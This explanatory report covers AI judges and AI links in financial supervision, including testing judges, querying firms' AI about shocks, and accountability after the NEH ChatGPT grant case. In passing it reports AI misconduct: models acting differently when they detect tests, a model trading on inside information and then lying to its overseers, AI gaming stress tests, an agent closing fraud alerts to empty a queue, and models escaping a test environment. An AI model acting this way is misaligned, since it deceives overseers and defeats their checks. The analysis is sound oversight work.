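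People can find errors of both kinds by reading some of the answers the judge passed. In the opening example, about 0.6% of the answers the first judge passed are wrong, compared with 3.2% for the judge that shares the chatbot's fault. In a random sample of 200 passed answers, reviewers would expect to find about one wrong answer in the first case and six in the second, where the chance of finding none is well under 1%. A sample this size is therefore enough to reveal a serious shared fault, provided the reviewers recognise the errors. They should mark the answers before they see the judge's verdict, and check facts against original documents instead of asking another chatbot.

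A sample of 200 would usually miss a rarer fault, such as a shared misconception that affects one answer in 2,000. The bank could look for such faults by sampling more answers on topics where mistakes would do the most harm, such as pension transfers.

Planted test cases give the bank more errors to test the judge on, but these may differ from the chatbot's own. If staff invent 100 wrong answers, they will probably include wrong fees and missing warnings, which a good judge catches easily. The judge could score 90% and still miss most of the chatbot's real mistakes. A better test uses real errors collected from complaints, staff corrections and samples reviewed by people. Fifty would be enough to tell a judge that misses 10% of such errors from one that misses 60%, since the first would miss about five and the second about 30.

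Hossain and colleagues suggest using about 100 cases with trusted answers to estimate how accurate the judges are and where their errors overlap. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, 100 ordinary cases would contain only about five errors, too few to measure the overlap. The bank would need to add known errors or label many more cases.

The bank should also keep some of the cases private. If a regulator publishes examples, developers may use them as training data, and both the chatbot and the judge could learn those answers without getting better at similar questions. Planted cases should look like ordinary customer conversations, because language models may behave differently when they detect a test.

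## A proposal to connect authorities' AI to firms' AI

A supervisor can examine every firm in a market, find nothing wrong, and still miss a danger that appears only when the firms all act at once. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada, who write in a personal capacity, think AI could help. They propose that central banks and supervisors acquire their own AI systems and link them directly to those of private firms. The authority's system could then query each firm's system about how it would react to a shock, and estimate the combined effect of the reactions.

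Danielsson and Uthemann proposed the idea in 2024 in *How the financial authorities can respond to AI threats to financial stability*, published on VoxEU. Their *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025) gives the fullest description of the mechanism.

### How the authority would question firms' systems

The link would be an API, a standard way for one program to send requests to another. An exercise could go like this:

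1. The authority's system sends every firm's system the same hypothetical shock, such as a 3% fall in government bond prices in one morning.
2. Each firm's system returns the trades it would make and the funds it would withdraw.
3. The authority's system adds up the replies, looks for firms that would sell or withdraw together, and estimates how far prices would move.
4. It sends out the new prices and asks again, until the replies settle or the sales spiral.
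5. It repeats the exercise with a policy response included, such as an offer by the central bank to buy bonds.

The authority's AI would mainly judge the firms as a group. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, suggests also using the link for ordinary supervision, to test whether a firm complies with the rules, and perhaps how its system decides on a loan application.

### Five firms and one bond market

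Suppose five firms own government bonds, and the market can absorb £5 billion of sales in a day. Each £1 billion beyond that lowers the price by 1%. The authority's system queries the firms' systems about a 3% fall and receives the replies in the first column (figures are invented, in billions of pounds).

| Firm | Sales after a 3% fall | Sales after a 5% fall | Sales after a 3% fall, with a central bank promise |
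|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Insurer | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Pension fund | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Bond fund | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Hedge fund | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Total | 7.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

No firm would sell more than £1.8 billion at first, so a supervisor looking at any one of them would see no problem. Together they would sell £7 billion, which is £2 billion more than the market could absorb, and the fall in bond prices would deepen from 3% to 5%. At that price they would sell £9 billion, and the fall would reach 7%. If the central bank promised to buy bonds once the fall reached 5%, the firms would sell only £4.5 billion. The market could absorb that, so the central bank might never have to buy anything.

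The least reliable number is the £5 billion that the market is assumed to absorb, because the authority cannot get it from the five firms' replies. Danielsson notes that there are no data on how large trades affect liquidity. If the market could absorb £7 billion, the first round of sales would be harmless. The authority would also have to question the firms that might buy, including foreign firms with no duty to reply.

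### Compared with stress tests and trade records

In a typical stress test, an authority gives banks a scenario and their staff spend weeks calculating the losses. The test mainly checks whether each bank has enough capital to survive, not how its asset sales would affect others. The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024, came closer to the proposal because participants could adjust their plans as conditions changed. In a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, Danielsson and Uthemann suggested that a link between authorities' AI and firms' AI could build on this exercise. Authorities could use the link to run many rounds and repeat them whenever firms' holdings changed.

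Trade records show what firms did, which makes them more reliable than any statement of intent. But they cover only events that happened, so if bond prices haven't fallen 10% since firms installed their current systems, the records can't show how those systems behave in such a fall.

### When people cannot confer in time

The best argument for the link is speed. When a shock hits, a bank can either stay, keeping its assets or buying more, or run, selling assets and withdrawing funds. If other banks run, the last to sell does worst. When the investment fund Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion, according to Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

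The choice depends on what a bank expects the others to do. Suppose that selling now would cost a bank £30 million. If it stays, it will earn £10 million if the others stay too, but lose £200 million if they run. If p is the probability that they run, the bank should run when

10 × (1 − p) − 200 × p < −30

which means when p is above about 19%. Now suppose the central bank has promised support that would limit the £200 million loss to £50 million. The bank should then stay unless p is above about 67%. A credible promise can therefore stop a run before it starts, while a bank that expects no help in time has more reason to sell.

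People need time to gather information and call colleagues before they decide, but AI systems could decide in seconds. Stress that might have taken days or weeks could therefore unfold in minutes or hours, according to VoxEU's *AI financial crises*, and a central bank's committee might not have met by then. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore want central banks to commit in advance to providing cash automatically when markets cross a set threshold. The link could help central banks choose that threshold by showing how much stress would make firms' systems sell together. Danielsson argues that switching off the firms' AI instead would not be easy, because firms would depend on it and a shutdown might cause more disruption.

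The forecast of a crisis that unfolds in minutes rests on economic theory and on past crashes that automated trading made worse. Nobody has observed a crisis of this kind. According to Danielsson, bank treasuries, which manage cash and funding, are already among the largest users of AI in banks. But he wrote in December 2025 that people still made most decisions in finance. As long as a treasurer has to approve each sale, the time needed for approval limits how fast the bank can sell.

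Danielsson and Uthemann would consider both rehearsing a crisis and letting AI manage one. They describe a central bank system that would test interventions over the links during a crisis and carry out the best one, either automatically or with a human on the loop. Speed is a better argument for rehearsal than for AI management, because officials can debate a rehearsed plan for months, but nobody could properly check a plan that a machine chose in seconds.

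### Whether a reply predicts what a firm would do

For simple trading software, the link could work better than asking people what they would do. If a firm runs an exact copy of its program on hypothetical prices and its current holdings, the output is the order the program would place. A manager in a stress exercise, by contrast, may expect to stay calmer than he would in a real crisis.

Systems that learn, or that use language models, are harder to question. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated AI investors deciding whether to take their money out of a fund. Those that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when strong economic conditions gave them no reason to. The economists attribute this to the "hot stove effect", the same overreaction to bad luck that made Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulated traders too cautious.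 Investors that used language models never withdrew in strong conditions, but were hard to predict in middling ones.

An authority would have to ask a language model the same question many times. If the model would sell £1 billion in half of its runs and £4 billion in the other half, the average of £2.5 billion matches neither amount.

Crises are also the events that AI systems have had the least chance to learn from. Danielsson estimates that they occur once every 43 years. In his earlier lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he accepts that an authority's own system would not withstand the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's objection that patterns in past behaviour can break down when policy changes. He argues that a well-designed system would still be very useful if it drew on confidential data and the firms' replies. That is reasonable for moderate shocks, but in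 an extreme one the firms' systems would also be extrapolating, and the firms' managers might overrule them.

A firm's AI could give a false reply without anyone at the firm intending it. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, who told a language model to obey securities law and maximise profits. The model traded on inside information and then gave its human overseers a false account of what it had done.

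### Firms that tune their replies

A bank has reasons to make its AI either understate or overstate how quickly the bank would sell. It will want to understate this if it thinks supervisors will demand more reserves from firms that would sell quickly. But if it thinks the central bank will design a rescue around the AI's replies, it gains by threatening to sell quickly.

Danielsson suggests asking several firms' systems how they would respond to the same policy, so that a firm gaming the exercise stands out. He would also send many versions of each question, which makes it harder for a firm to work out which reply would benefit it most. If one hedge fund's system would sell nothing while similar funds would sell £2 billion each, a supervisor should ask why. The fund may have an honest reason, such as owning bonds that mature next week. But the comparison won't reveal gaming if every firm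 distorts its replies in the same way.

An authority could also check replies against later trades. Suppose a bank's system replied that it would sell £200 million after a 1% fall, and the bank sold £900 million the next time prices fell by 1%. The authority would know that either the reply was wrong or somebody had overruled the system. Small falls happen often enough to check replies this way, but 10% falls are too rare.

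Asking more often also gives firms more practice at passing the tests. Danielsson warns that AI can get a portfolio through a stress test without reducing the underlying risk. The questions also reveal what the authority is thinking about. A hedge fund asked about central bank purchases after a 5% fall may guess that the central bank is considering them and trade on that guess. Varying the questions would help here too, because most would describe policies that nobody intends to adopt.

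### Who gets to see the replies

The replies are themselves valuable, because a rival who knew that the hedge fund would sell £2.6 billion of bonds after a 5% fall could sell first.

Danielsson responds to confidentiality concerns by saying that the link deals with reactions rather than data, and that an authority might not need access to the technology behind those reactions. This would be less intrusive than giving supervisors a copy of the model, one possible form of access for Project Noor. Danielsson opposes making firms open up their models because doing so would undermine their competitiveness and give attackers more to target.

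However, an outsider who asked enough questions could use the replies to build a working imitation of a firm's model. Danielsson himself lists this, known as model extraction, among the ways to attack AI. He also expects authorities to hire private companies to run the links, so one contractor could hold the crisis plans of several competing banks. The proposal includes a legal framework, which would have to specify who can read the replies and when to delete them.

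The economists recommend that authorities share information through federated learning, in which each authority trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting weights. In May 2025 they thought the weights were likely to be much less sensitive than the data. In their September article for the Systemic Risk Centre, they wrote that there was practically no way to trace weights back to individual data points. They report no test of this, so an authority should try to recover its own data from the weights before sharing them.

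### Whether the link would spread faults

The most serious objection comes from Danielsson's own slides of August 2026. He expects most authorities to end up using the same few models as the firms, and so to share their blind spots. When every institution then reports the same picture, people will take the agreement as evidence that the picture is correct.

In the five-firm example, a spreadsheet could add up the firms' answers. A blind spot in the authority's model would do more harm earlier, when the authority chooses which shocks to ask about. If its model and the firms' models all overlook the possible failure of a small payments company, nobody will ask about the effects of that failure. Danielsson describes the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model, as the exception among authorities. Even a separate model gives limited protection, because models from different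 developers often make the same mistakes. The authority's staff could write some of the scenarios without consulting a model.

The link could also cause trouble directly. If a firm's system mistook a hypothetical bank failure for news and started selling, other systems would detect the falling prices and might sell too. The obvious precaution is to send the questions to a copy of the system that cannot trade and does not learn from them, but isolation can fail. Danielsson recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An attacker who took over the authority's end of the link could also use it to try to reach every connected firm.

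In their article for the Systemic Risk Centre, the economists recommend buying systems from suppliers in the authority's own country and monitoring how many firms depend on the same ones. These measures would give the authority more control, but it could still make the same mistakes as the firms.

### What authorities have done so far

Danielsson and Uthemann do not name any authority that has built or tested such a link, which they called "technically straightforward" in their September 2025 article. Nearly a year later, Danielsson still described supervision as relying on PDF reports, database dumps, inspections and conversations. The FCA lets firms' software read its rulebook, but that connection does not show the FCA how the firms would behave in a crisis. The FCA's planned market-monitoring agent would look at trading, and the FCA has not proposed using the agent to question firms' systems.

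The economists test uses of AI in regulation with six questions, listed in World Commerce Review's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*. They ask whether there are enough data, the rules are fixed, the objectives are clear, the authority decides alone, responsibility can be attributed, and mistakes would be catastrophic. Using the link to check a bank against a fixed rule does fairly well on this test. Using it to choose a rescue during a crisis does badly, because past crises are few, the objectives shift, several authorities share the decision, and a mistake could be enormously expensive.

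Authorities could start with an exercise, which would cost less than linking their AI to banks' AI. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) of the International Monetary Fund recommends system-wide exercises that include AI-enabled scenarios. An authority could run one in which each bank's treasurer and its AI system answer the same questions separately. If the treasurer would sell £500 million of bonds and the system would sell £2 billion, the bank would need to fix that discrepancy before anyone built a link.

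## Who answers for an AI judge's verdict

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, writers and research institutions, in part because ChatGPT had linked their projects to diversity, equity and inclusion. A federal judge in New York, Colleen McMahon, ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful. She also rejected the government's attempt to distance itself from what the chatbot had written.

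McMahon had to decide whose verdict it is when officials act on a machine's answer. A financial supervisor that uses an AI judge could face the same question, although the grants had nothing to do with finance and ChatGPT was judging descriptions of research, not another AI system.

### How ChatGPT's answers became the government's

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. Its staff had rated grants from President Biden's term as having a low, medium or high connection with DEI and related subjects, or marked them "not applicable". Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, then looked for more grants to cancel.

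McMahon (2026) describes in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* how Justin Fox, one of the two officials involved, used ChatGPT on the grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted in a short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required an answer that began with yes or no and stayed under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither official read the grant applications.

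The prompt served as a rubric, and the words "at all" set the threshold almost as low as possible. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes and for a project to recover ancient Jewish texts. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them.

The officials based the cancellations on ChatGPT's answers, the NEH staff's ratings, keyword searches and whether a grant dated from Biden's term. They merged ChatGPT's reasons and the staff's ratings into one spreadsheet, which made it harder to see where each verdict came from.

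DOGE staff drafted the cancellation letters, typed the signature of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, and sent them. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written some of the reasons for the cancellations. He noticed that some of the grants showed no connection with DEI and asked the two DOGE officials to spare them, but they refused.

According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), the government argued in court that the exchange with ChatGPT only provided context and had not tainted the final decisions. McMahon summarised this defence as "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT". She rejected it and treated the classifications as the government's own, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers.

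### What carries over to finance

McMahon ruled for the grant holders because the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and because DOGE had no legal authority to make them. None of these grounds depends on how often ChatGPT was right, so the ruling gives no guidance on how accurate a supervisor's AI judge has to be. It also comes from a trial court, whose decisions can be appealed and do not bind other judges.

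Any lesson for financial supervision is therefore drawn by analogy, though the analogy is quite close. A supervisor that builds an AI judge chooses the model, writes the rubric and sets the threshold. If it then sends a broker a finding based on the judge's output, it has done everything that made ChatGPT's classifications the government's own.

The analogy is weaker when a supervisor relies on an AI judge that somebody else designed. If an authority accepts scores from a bank's own judge, which applies a rubric the bank wrote, the authority adopts a verdict without having set the criterion. A court would probably still hold the authority responsible for its decision, but could not apply McMahon's reasoning unchanged.

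### The firm, the supervisor and the supplier

In a hypothetical case that shows how the responsibilities divide, a broker's chatbot tells 300 customers that a fund cannot lose money. The broker bought an AI judge to catch such answers, but it passed all 300. The supervisor's own AI judge then flags 500 answers in the broker's records, including 200 sound ones, and the supervisor fines the broker for all 500.

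| | What it answers for | What may follow from the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | The 300 misleading answers, even though its judge passed them | Compensation for customers and a fine |
| Supervisor | The decision to fine the broker for 500 answers instead of 300 | A court or tribunal cancels or reduces the fine |
| Supplier of the broker's judge | Whatever it promised the broker about the judge | A claim by the broker under the contract |

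One party's mistake does not excuse another's. The broker still misled 300 people, even if the supervisor miscounted, and it cannot tell those customers to recover their money from the supplier.

Of those responsible for a verdict, the supervisor is also the least likely to have to pay for a mistake. UK legislation, for example, protects the FCA from most claims for damages over how it does its job, unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights law. A broker that loses clients because of a mistaken finding may get the finding overturned and still bear the loss. This makes it more important that the broker can contest the finding early.

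### What IOSCO and the Financial Stability Board ask

IOSCO's toolkit of 25 May 2026, the source of the four levels of human involvement, has three layers, according to Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 6 2026* (2026):

- risk areas that may deserve a supervisor's attention
- tools for overseeing governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and recordkeeping and reporting
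- indicators for monitoring how firms adopt and use AI, with ways to get that information from them

IOSCO also produced a separate extract for supervisors to use during inspections. The toolkit is not binding, and A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026) notes that it complements national frameworks and does not replace them.

IOSCO's AI supervisory toolkit covers all types of AI system, including agents, as Regulation Tomorrow reports. An inspector could therefore use it to ask who approved the rubric for a bank's AI judge, what the supplier disclosed about the model and how long the bank keeps the verdicts. But IOSCO designed the toolkit for overseeing AI that regulated firms use, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026). A broker would need another source to learn what standard a supervisor's own AI judge should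 meet.

On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a draft of 12 practices for financial firms. The FSB accepts that firms may need AI to do some of the monitoring of other AI systems, but it says firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of it. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes this approach to the limits of human review at scale.

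Under the draft, firms should also give each agent only the permissions it needs for its task and require human approval for high-risk actions, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. One reason is that an agent could depart from the firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly.

To make oversight possible, the FSB suggests recording an agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome, including how the agent interpreted success. Suppose a bank tells an agent to clear a backlog of 2,000 fraud alerts. If the agent takes success to mean an empty queue, it may close alerts that it should have sent to an investigator, and a log that recorded only "2,000 alerts closed" would not show the mistake.

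In its response to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase recommends that firms be able to tell an agent's actions apart from those of people and ordinary software, for instance by giving each agent its own identifier. SEBI's investigators could use a record of who or what took each action in their case against one of the bank's units, since they need to know how the disputed orders came about.

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent needs a person's approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A bank might let its AI judge approve routine answers about opening hours but require a person to sign off before the judge closes a complaint about lost savings.

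The FSB also dropped from the draft a suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports the FSB's view that an agent's actions can change when it gets new tools or prompts.

The change also avoids confusion about responsibility. A regulator can ban a dishonest employee from the industry, and the threat of a ban may keep employees honest, but it cannot deter an AI judge. If a bank recorded the judge as the "employee" who approved an answer, the form would name an approver that nobody could hold responsible.

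The Financial Stability Board's guidance is not binding. No one could enforce it unless a national supervisor put it into its own rules or a bank promised to follow it.

### What the supplier owes

A supplier's responsibility depends mainly on its contract. In the June draft, the FSB advises firms to secure rights to information, access and audits. If a supplier won't disclose enough, the firm can test the system more thoroughly, limit it to low-risk tasks or have people watch it more closely. The firm can also ask for a warranty (a promise about the product) or an indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses). If none of this is enough, the FSB says the firm may decide not to use the product.

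Warranties are harder to write for a judge than for most software. A warranty that the judge is 95% accurate means little without a description of the test. Sarkar's judge, for instance, was much more accurate under one FCA principle than under the other. A useful warranty would name the version, the rubric and the set of cases, and give the catch rate and false alarm rate separately. It would also have to lapse or renew when the supplier updates the model.

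An indemnity may be worth less than it seems. Suppose a bank pays £150,000 a year for an AI judge, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to two years' fees. The judge misses an error that costs customers £4 million. Even if the supplier admits fault, it pays £300,000 and the bank pays the other £3.7 million. A higher limit would make the supplier take more care, but it would probably also raise the price.

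A supervisor that buys an AI judge should also obtain a contractual right to disclose the judge's version, settings and test results to firms that face a finding. If the supervisor bases a finding on the judge's output, the accused firm will ask how the judge works, and the supplier may reply that this is a trade secret. The supervisor will have little bargaining power to obtain this right once a case has begun.

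### A human on the hook

Fines on a company fall largely on its shareholders, who did not choose the judge or write the rubric. The UK also makes individuals answerable through its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The regulators approve the people in the most senior roles, each of whom has a written statement of their responsibilities.

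A regulator can take action against a senior manager if it proves that:

1. the firm broke a rule,
2. the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time, and
3. the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

The last condition means that a manager's liability for an AI judge's wrong verdict depends on how she chose, tested and supervised the judge.

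A case involving ordinary software suggests how a manager might be held responsible for an AI judge. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its supplier adequately. A manager who buys an AI judge relying on the supplier's claims, and never tests it, would be taking a similar risk.

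It may be hard to identify which manager is responsible for an AI judge's verdict. The head of compliance may have written the judge's rubric, while the chief operating officer bought the model and the head of retail banking runs the chatbot that the judge checks. If the chatbot gives customers bad advice, each manager can point to a decision that someone else made. The managers' statements of responsibilities should prevent this, but only if the bank has updated them to cover the judge.

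Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, has called for "a human on the hook". That person is accountable for the result even if she never saw the answer that caused the harm, whereas a human in the loop may be a junior employee who approves individual answers.

Before chatbots became common in banking, the academics Ross Buckley, Dirk Zetzsche, Douglas Arner and Brian Tang made a similar case in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2021). They argued that personal responsibility is the most effective way to regulate financial AI because it removes the "black box" defence, in which a manager escapes liability by saying that nobody understood the model.

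When a manager is responsible for an AI judge, a regulator can use emails and meeting minutes to establish what she knew about the model's errors and what she did about them. It doesn't have to prove what happened inside the language model, which may be impossible. The manager also has a reason to find out how the judge performs before anything goes wrong.

The argument depends on the person held responsible having enough power to change what happens. In the NEH case, McDonald's name was on the letters, but he did not know how ChatGPT had been used and could not save the grants he wanted to keep. Punishing someone in his position would not have improved the verdicts. It would have been fairer and more useful to hold responsible the people who chose the tool and wrote the question.

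### Approving by habit

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and raised a more general objection. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight that such policies ask of them, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them.

Suppose an AI judge sends an official 3,000 flags, of which 900 are wrong. She correctly rejects 30 and signs the other 2,970. Of the flags she signed, 870 are wrong, or 29%, compared with 30% of the original flags. Her review has barely improved their accuracy, but a court or a member of the public who saw the signatures might reasonably think that somebody had checked each flag.

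An official who has agreed with the AI judge 200 times in a row has some reason to expect it to be right again, and she may not have time to read every conversation. She may therefore accept its verdict without checking it, even if she isn't lazy.

Personal responsibility could make this worse. If the official rejects a flag and the broker turns out to have cheated customers, the file will show that she ignored a warning. If she approves a flag that turns out to be wrong, she can say that the system and her colleagues agreed. So approving is safer for her even when she has doubts. An employer that wants honest reviews would have to treat wrongly approving a flag as seriously as wrongly rejecting one.

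Ascher argues that agencies should use language models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the work. If this means that an official must review every verdict in full, an AI judge saves little time. If validating the system as a whole is enough, officials could meet the standard, for example by checking random samples and ending use of the judge when its errors exceed a limit they set beforehand.

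The person accountable for an AI judge's verdicts would do better to check the system than to check every verdict. A senior manager cannot read 3,000 conversations, but she can insist on a monthly sample of 200 and ask why the false alarm rate has doubled. Checking the system is enough for low-stakes uses, such as choosing which conversations staff should read. Before a particular firm is fined, somebody must also examine the evidence in that case, because a low average error rate does not show that this firm broke a rule.

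### What a firm needs to contest a finding

Suppose the SEC runs an AI judge over 40,000 recommendations from a broker's chatbot. The judge flags 1,200 as unsuitable for the customer, and the SEC accuses the broker of 1,200 breaches. To defend itself properly, the broker needs to know that an AI judge flagged the recommendations. It also needs to see the conversations, the rubric and the reasons for the accusation, and to be able to reach a person with the authority to change the result.

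The judge's error rates could decide the size of the case. If it catches 90% of unsuitable recommendations and wrongly flags 2% of suitable ones, simple algebra gives the likely number of real breaches among the flags. With U as the number of unsuitable recommendations:

0.90 × U + 0.02 × (40,000 − U) = 1,200

U comes to about 455, so around 409 of the flags are right and 791 are wrong. If the false alarm rate is 0.5%, about 1,006 are right and 194 are wrong. The same 1,200 flags could therefore support a case more than twice as large, depending on the false alarm rate, which the broker may never see.

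Testing the current version of an AI judge also gives weak evidence about an earlier one. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, neither side can rerun it. The SEC would need to have kept the inputs, outputs and settings, and ideally a working copy of the model.

US law secures some of this, mostly through rules that Congress and the courts made long before anyone used an AI judge.

| What the broker needs | What US law secures | What it leaves open |
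|---|---|---|
| Notice | The facts and law behind the charges | No general duty to say that AI found the breaches |
| Reasons | An explanation of the agency's decision | The judge's written reasons may not be why it reached its verdict |
| Records | The material that decision-makers considered | The broker may have to sue to get all of it |
| The judge's version | Access, if it is part of those records | No general duty to keep the old model working |
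| Error rates | In court, a chance to challenge unreliable expert evidence | No general duty to measure them |
| Human review | A decision by officials, and then review by judges | No right to have a person recheck every flag |

The SEC can bring some cases before its own administrative judges. In those cases, the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, entitles the broker to notice of the facts and law at issue and to a decision with reasons. If the broker loses, it can appeal to the commission and then to a federal court.

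When a court reviews an agency's decision under that act, it needs the whole record. McMahon cites the rule that the record includes everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. An AI judge's rubric and verdicts should normally be part of it if officials relied on them. An agency also has to defend its decision on the reasons it had at the time, even if a later explanation would have justified the same result.

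The NEH case shows how long it can take to enforce these rights. The grant holders first sued on 1 May 2025. The government produced 27 documents as the complete record. None of them mentioned generative AI. In December McMahon found the record incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT for the first time.

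Before the extra evidence came out, McMahon had concluded that the grant holders had not shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE acted without legal authority. With the fuller record, they won that claim. A broker that accepted the first set of documents might likewise never learn that an AI judge had been involved, or how much the officials had relied on it.

In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, that a defendant is entitled to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The SEC therefore has to bring such a case in federal court, where the defendant can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. If an expert presents the AI judge's results, the court can consider the judge's known or potential error rate when deciding whether the evidence is reliable enough for the jury to hear. An agency that never measured the error rate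 would find it harder to show that the results are reliable.

FINRA is a private organisation, but securities law requires it to bring specific charges, let the accused firm defend itself, keep a record and explain its sanctions. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. These protections are useful because FINRA already uses AI in dozens of areas, but they do not guarantee access to an AI judge's error rates.

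Human review depends partly on policy. Atkins's refusal to base SEC enforcement on algorithmic detection alone is a sensible limit, but a later chairman could abandon it more easily than Congress could repeal a law. His policy also leaves open how thoroughly staff must check an alert before they rely on it.

Supervisors can reasonably object to disclosing everything, because a broker that knew the exact threshold and rubric could tune its chatbot to pass while still giving poor advice. A court can reduce much of this risk by letting only the broker's lawyers and independent experts see the sensitive details. Those lawyers and experts could then test the AI judge on the disputed conversations without showing the broker's developers how to evade it.

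The broker has far fewer rights before the SEC makes a formal decision than after. Courts generally won't review an alert or the opening of an investigation, because neither is a final decision. If a false alarm starts an inquiry, the broker may spend a year and several million dollars producing documents before the SEC drops the case. The broker will then have no finding to appeal, and the SEC might not tell it that an AI judge's mistake started the inquiry.
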